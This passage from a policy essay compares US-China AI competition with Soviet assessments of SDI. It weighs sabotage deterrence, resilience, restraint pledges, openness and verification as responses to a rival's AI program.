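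Several American institutions now study these differences. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a June 2026 discussion, asks why the two countries have chosen different strategies. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security, considers how either country might gain or lose power as AGI develops, which leaves open the possibility that the first to build it would not come out ahead.

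### Comparing this evidence with the Soviet record

The public evidence about Chinese and American beliefs is roughly like what Western analysts had on Soviet beliefs in the mid-1980s: speeches, plans, official summaries of meetings, and articles by experts who may or may not influence their governments. FitzGerald found that the Soviet material often repeated doctrine and contained little technical judgment, and "winning the AI race" is now a similar stock phrase.

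Historians eventually used internal papers such as Kataev's to correct the picture of the Soviet Union. No comparable collection is available for American or Chinese AI policy, so it is difficult to tell whether Chinese leaders invest in AI because they fear an American AGI, because they want economic growth, or because ministries and companies are seeking money.

AI spending is also weaker evidence of what a government believes than SDI spending was. Data centers have commercial, scientific and military uses, while laser battle stations would have had few uses outside war. A government might build data centers even if it thought AGI was impossible. Better evidence that it believed in a decisive, lasting lead would be a risky or expensive choice that made little sense otherwise, such as secretly preparing to sabotage a rival's laboratories or giving up large export earnings to slow the rival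 down. An outsider would still have to rule out ordinary espionage and trade protection as explanations.

### What rivals can observe

Outsiders can judge the first two beliefs, about feasibility and timing, much better than anyone could judge SDI in the 1980s, when there was no finished defense to test. Millions of people use AI systems, and researchers in any country can test newly released models on the same problems every few months and record the improvement.

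SDI's planned deployment dates passed without any weapons in orbit, but AI companies have released working products. The fact that optimists about SDI were wrong is therefore a poor reason to expect optimists about AI to be wrong.

Tests of released models provide much less evidence about the last two beliefs. A model that scores well in mathematics may still be unable to find submarines, and a country's lead on public tests may differ from the lead held by its best unreleased model. The most important military effects would appear only in a war.

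Arnold argues that even the pace of progress will be hard for rival governments to track. He was criticizing a proposal that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This deterrence works only if states can recognize such a project in time. Governments can count chips and photograph data centers, but chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms, designs and training data may matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost much less to develop than leading American models. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

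Progress could also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to detect and interpret. Arnold adds that the work is spread across many laboratories, some with several sites, and that at least a dozen in the United States are building advanced models. Spying on them is also dangerous, because a government can use the same access to monitor a rival or to steal its methods, and the target cannot easily tell which it is doing.

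He describes two errors American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence when it was really preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model design and learn of a breakthrough too late. Fear of the second error makes the first more likely, because a government that thinks a missed warning would be fatal will act on weaker evidence.

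The DeepSeek example only partly supports Arnold's argument. Officials did not anticipate the model, but they learned about it because the company released it, and outsiders could then examine it. A secret model would be harder to learn about. Arnold notes that Chinese firms increasingly publish their models, which helps American analysts somewhat. He thinks China still has the easier task overall, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese ones are difficult to infiltrate. Soviet analysts had a similar advantage because they could read about SDI in congressional testimony and *Aviation Week*.

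American and Chinese analysts could also misjudge each other's data centers, as the Pentagon misjudged Sary Shagan. They can use satellite images to identify a building and estimate its power supply, but not to tell whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress could ever be good enough to justify a war.

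In the 1980s, the Pentagon planned to make missed interceptions look like hits so that Moscow would overestimate American defenses. Arnold expects a government close to superintelligence to do the opposite and understate its progress, to avoid provoking sabotage. Companies that need investors, however, have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. A foreign analyst would have to decide whether a laboratory that reported no progress was hiding a success, and whether one that reported a breakthrough was telling the truth.

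Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, thinks this uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI, because governments are most likely to misjudge each other while nobody knows who has what. In her paper for the 2025 collection, she argues that faster and more open development could make the world safer by ending the uncertainty sooner. Brundage thinks the speed is itself dangerous because competition is already pushing companies to cut corners on safety. Competition could also make companies more secretive, and Kreps's argument depends on openness as much as on speed.

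## What the Soviet case implies for responding to a rival's AI program

A government that fears a rival's AI has to choose a policy before anyone knows how well that AI will work, as Soviet leaders did with SDI. American researchers have proposed threatening to sabotage a dangerous project, making one's own country harder to hurt, exchanging assurances, or getting through the uncertain period quickly and openly. The Soviet record is a useful test of these proposals because historians now know roughly what SDI could do. A good policy would have served Moscow whether SDI was impossible or only decades away.

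These proposals draw mainly on the history of nuclear deterrence. Fearon discusses SDI directly, but applying the wider Soviet record to the proposals is an argument, not one of their findings.

### Threatening sabotage

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. They expect that if a state seeks a monopoly on superintelligence, a rival will sabotage the training of its models or, if necessary, attack its data centers and their power supply. If every state expects this, none should seek a monopoly. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, they urge the United States to say openly that it would retaliate against such projects, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

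Game theory gives some support to the prediction that states will be tempted to sabotage a rival's AI program. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeating the game also makes it worse, even though repetition often helps players cooperate. The result depends on the payoffs Root assigned, and while it shows that sabotage may be likely, it doesn't show that sabotage would keep the peace.

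Michael Mazarr, who criticized MAIM with two RAND colleagues, summarizes their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is hard to believe because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold for attacking, and a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Mazarr adds that peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM would have both sides constantly ready to launch one.

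The missing threshold is a serious problem even for a good intelligence agency. Suppose the agency watches 20 foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If it has a 90 percent chance of recognizing the real bid and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the others, it should expect an average of 0.9 correct warnings and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be false.

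If Moscow had followed a policy like MAIM and believed Teller's claims about the X-ray laser, it would have sabotaged Livermore and risked a war to stop a weapon that was nowhere near ready. The Pentagon could have made the same mistake about the lasers at Sary Shagan.

An early attack on SDI would have been a poor choice for the Soviet Union even if the system had been feasible. The United States could not have launched hundreds of battle stations in secret, so the Soviet Union could wait and prepare to destroy them in orbit. Its antisatellite programs were a kind of sabotage threat against the finished system, which was easier to see and hit than a laboratory. A supporter of MAIM could answer that a rival might not be able to wait in the case of AI. If a model can rapidly improve itself, its developer may move from research to an overwhelming lead too quickly for a rival to act in between.

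Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, and think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. The threat of war would therefore be least believable early on, when sabotage had the best chance of working.

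### Riding out the transition

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out a first strike can still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that a rival would gain little by attacking it, and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as its rivals created them. The strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down. Mueller's paper in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues describes defensive measures of this kind, such as hardening and concealing AGI facilities.

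This proposal is the closest to the countermeasures the Soviet Union planned after 1986. The approach suited Moscow well. If SDI was impossible, the Soviet Union lost only the cost of some studies and a few antisatellite weapons. If SDI was feasible but late, it could build the countermeasures into the missiles due in the mid-1990s.

Rideout is harder to do cheaply against AI because AI could threaten a country in so many ways. In the earlier hedging example, a countermeasure costing 2 was worth buying against a loss of 100 if the danger was above 2 percent. Suppose AI could cause the same loss by ten routes, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and better tracking of submarines, and blocking each one costs 2. Blocking all ten costs 20, so the danger must be above 20 percent to justify the expense, the same threshold as for the rival missile shield in the original example.

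This arithmetic is probably too pessimistic, since some measures block several routes at once and many are useful even if AGI never arrives. For instance, better network security also stops ordinary criminals. Jackson, writing for RAND, argues that AI's value to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption. On this view, resilience could help a country compete even if no rival attacked it.

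A more serious weakness is that Rideout requires time to prepare countermeasures. Soviet designers thought they had until about 2000 to prepare for beam weapons. If self-improving AI led to an "intelligence explosion," which Rendall and colleagues consider possible, a country might survive the first shock but find its countermeasures already obsolete. Rideout therefore works best if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps.

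### Restraint and assurance

Under Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. They would also improve their intelligence on each other's progress, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their societies and AI infrastructure more resilient. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part because he doubts that promises alone could overcome the two countries' distrust.

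He expects AI to make large gains in some fields and slow gains in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for example, may be too complex for even a very intelligent system to master quickly. He reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not expect a profound strategic disadvantage soon. If either government came to expect one, he thinks it might be tempted to undermine the other's AI industry.

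Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make its promises believable. They call the worst outcome "trampling," meaning that the United States uses overwhelming AI to threaten another country's survival. In their model, a rival refrains from attacking first only if:

probability of being trampled ≤ cost of a preventive war ÷ loss from being trampled

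Suppose the rival would lose 20 from the war and 100 from being trampled. It then holds back as long as the probability of being trampled is no more than 20 percent. If it is certain the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage, it must be at least 80 percent sure of American restraint to hold back. But suppose it sees only a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it. It would then hold back even if it thought the United States was 80 percent likely to abuse the advantage, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 20 percent.

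This helps explain why doubt that a rival's technology will work can be stabilizing. Under these assumptions, a Soviet leader who gave SDI a 5 percent chance of working would have had no reason to attack, even if he completely distrusted Reagan. The skeptical Soviet reports may have done more to prevent a rash response than any American promise, although there is little sign that Moscow ever seriously considered an attack.

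Promises reassure a rival least when it is confident that the technology will work. Patell and Guest point out that a country's present behavior is weak evidence of what it would do with far more power, and that its leaders may change. Making a large sacrifice upfront does not prove peaceful intent, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding an attack than a peaceful one does, and would make the same sacrifice. A public pledge helps more if breaking it would seriously harm the country, but the damage to its reputation might be small compared with the gains from dominating the world.

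Moscow had good reason to worry about changes in American policy, since Washington reinterpreted the ABM Treaty and later left it. Reagan's offer to share SDI technology did little to persuade Moscow because nothing bound his successors to it. Congress's resistance to tests in space was more useful, since Moscow could observe it and Reagan could not easily overrule it. This suggests that promises about AI would be more believable if breaking them required several institutions to agree. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea when they cover congressional war powers. They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, though a rival would need some way to confirm that the military used those models.

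MAIM's defenders reject this approach. Patell and Guest quote *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which says that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." This objection is fair if the promise has to hold forever, but Patell and Guest reply that the promise may only need to hold until the rival catches up or gains some other advantage.

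### Faster and more visible progress

Sarah Kreps uses Jervis's account of the security dilemma to argue for moving quickly through the uncertain period before AGI. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union clashed repeatedly over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while still unsure of each other's nuclear capabilities and intentions. Once AGI arrives, she expects it to help by simulating how a rival might react to a blockade or sanctions.

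Kreps assumes that governments and leading companies can see test results, computing power used in training and other signs of progress, even if the models' designs stay secret. She suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use. She admits that a country that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it. She estimates that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade.

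A clearer view of what each side's weapons programs could do would have helped a great deal in the 1980s. The American Physical Society's study of beam weapons gave its readers a much better idea of how far existing lasers were from useful weapons. The 1989 visit to Sary Shagan corrected a specific American mistake, at least for those willing to change their minds. Neither the study nor the visit required the United States or the Soviet Union to build weapons faster.

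Speed would have helped much less than openness. If SDI was impossible, a faster program would have failed sooner, but at great expense. Early successes such as the 1984 interception could also have caused more alarm before the failures became clear. If SDI was feasible, a faster program would have given Soviet designers less of the time they needed to develop countermeasures. The record supports Kreps's case for openness better than her case for speed.

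Brundage supports his warning about cutting corners on safety by noting that companies that once held back a new model for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. A writer for Australia's Lowy Institute goes further, warning that each government might release an AI it knew to be unsafe for fear that the other would do so first.

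*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that believing the winner would gain a decisive advantage undermines the case for racing. If superintelligence would let the winner dominate everyone else, rivals who are behind have a strong reason to attack before the race is over. If it would not, winning is worth much less. This is a strong argument against racing for dominance, but a country could still want advanced AI for economic reasons, as many of the companies building it do.

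### Pacing and the problem of definition

Another option is to slow the development of the most capable AI systems so that safety research and governments can keep up. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety both alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race. They think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so it may still be possible to avoid one.

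A slowdown without disclosure would prolong the uncertain period that worries Kreps, because rivals would have to guess whether progress had really slowed. The most important thing to monitor may be how much AI research AI systems already do, since this could make progress suddenly accelerate. The American policy group IFP recommends that companies publish information about this, and that Congress require more openness about risk management and incidents. These measures are meant to inform Americans, but Chinese analysts could also read anything the companies published.

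Any agreed pace also needs a limit that both sides understand the same way, which the word "laboratory" did not provide at Reykjavik. An AI agreement could limit the computing power used to train a model, which can at least be measured. But developers might reach the same capability with less computing power, as DeepSeek did, and companies could improve a model after training. A limit based on capability would address the danger more directly, but the two governments would have to agree on the tests.

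Vaynman and Volpe, in the 2025 collection, doubt that traditional arms control can solve this, because the civilian and military uses of AI are so similar that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize, perhaps with special hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and foreign markets. The proposal would help rivals tell a weapon from a commercial product, but it would not help them tell whether a commercial model could quickly design weapons.

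### Who could check

Moscow's independent technical review of SDI judged the technology fairly well but was much less successful at influencing spending. A similar review of AI would need access to unreleased models, enough money to test them properly, and direct contact with the people who approve budgets. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI evaluator, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

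Even a well-funded evaluator would have trouble judging a foreign program. In 1949, American aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test, and some senior officials still didn't want to believe the result. West Point's Modern War Institute, which recounts this episode, expects no comparable signal when a country first deploys superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, and that existing tests of its abilities are often imprecise.

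A reviewer has to examine the rival's intentions as well as the technology. During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American project, which Roosevelt approved in October 1941. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Hitler decided against an atomic program in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago. The Americans were right that a bomb was possible but overestimated Germany's effort to build one. The Soviets had the opposite problem with SDI, because the American effort was real but the technology was far from ready.

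Scientific contact could help with both kinds of error. Soviet and American physicists could compare estimates of laser power without revealing secrets, because the basic physics was public. AI researchers in rival countries could develop shared methods for testing dangerous abilities. Contact is riskier when it involves unreleased models, since a visitor who learns how capable a model is might also learn how to build one. Governments would have to agree in advance on what visitors could see. Soviet officials argued for more than two years before agreeing on this for Sary Shagan, even though the laser there was already obsolete.

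Negotiators can also make progress without agreeing about the technology, as Sakharov recognized when he advised Moscow to stop linking missile cuts to SDI. Governments could likewise reach AI agreements on incidents, nuclear command or terrorist use of biological weapons without first settling who may build superintelligence. Root found that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation more attractive. But Sakharov's argument depended on the Soviet Union being able to respond in time. A government that accepted limits on its own AI would need the same assurance, which would be harder to provide if a rival could pull ahead within months.

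### Who would gain at home

Soviet ministries also used SDI to protect projects they already wanted, and the organizations that would carry out these policies could do the same. Companies could relabel data centers and security contracts they had planned anyway as part of a Rideout program. One safeguard would be to ask, for each project, what the government would have bought without the rival's program.

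Sabotaging a rival's program would strengthen intelligence agencies and military cyber units. Their evidence would be mostly secret, so outsiders would find it hard to challenge. Faster development would benefit the AI companies, which would also supply much of the evidence for how fast a rival was moving. Fewer organizations with large budgets would naturally support restraint. Gorbachev eventually overcame this problem, but only after his government had approved most of what the defense industry asked for.

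Claims made in one country can also help lobbyists in the other, as American claims about SDI did in Moscow. The Modern War Institute advises American officials to tone down sweeping talk of AI "Wunderwaffen" (wonder weapons) to avoid worsening the nuclear competition with Russia and China. This would have almost no downside, and it would have been good advice for SDI's promoters too.

### Where the comparison fails

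SDI was one government program with one military task, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that this is why scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include a race in military AI. Congress could slow SDI by cutting its budget, but no legislature has the same control over AI, because private companies in several countries are developing it with investors' money and sometimes release it for anyone to copy.

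The Soviet Union also had a cheap response to a single threat. No known countermeasure would work as cheaply against every use of AI, although some uses may have one that does. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help countries hide their nuclear forces as well as find them, for example by running underwater drones that imitate missile submarines. A country worried only about its nuclear deterrent may therefore have affordable options, but decoys would not keep a country from falling far behind economically.

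AI could reverse offense's cost advantage over defense, which made SDI look hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Interceptors that cheap might pass Nitze's test of cost at the margin, which SDI's satellites failed. But the enemy could also use robot factories to build missiles and decoys. The defender would gain a cost advantage only if it had such factories well before its rival, and its interceptors would still have to tell real warheads from decoys.

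A failed AI program could also be more dangerous than a failed SDI. If SDI's lasers had not worked, the United States would have wasted its money and the Soviet Union would have been no worse off. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to build superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including its rivals. A Soviet official who doubted SDI had less reason to worry about it, but a Chinese official who doubted that the United States could control a superintelligence would have more. The United States and China therefore each have an interest in the other's safety work that had no real equivalent in the 1980s.

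Finally, the skeptics' success with SDI is weak evidence that skeptics of AI are right. SDI is memorable partly because it fell so far short of its original aim, and a comparison with the atomic bomb would suggest the opposite lesson. SDI's critics also had specific reasons for doubt, which they could quantify in kilojoules, satellites and dollars. Fearon gives similar reasons to doubt a perfect AI-designed missile shield, but they do not apply to AI that writes software or finds weaknesses in computer networks, which companies already sell.
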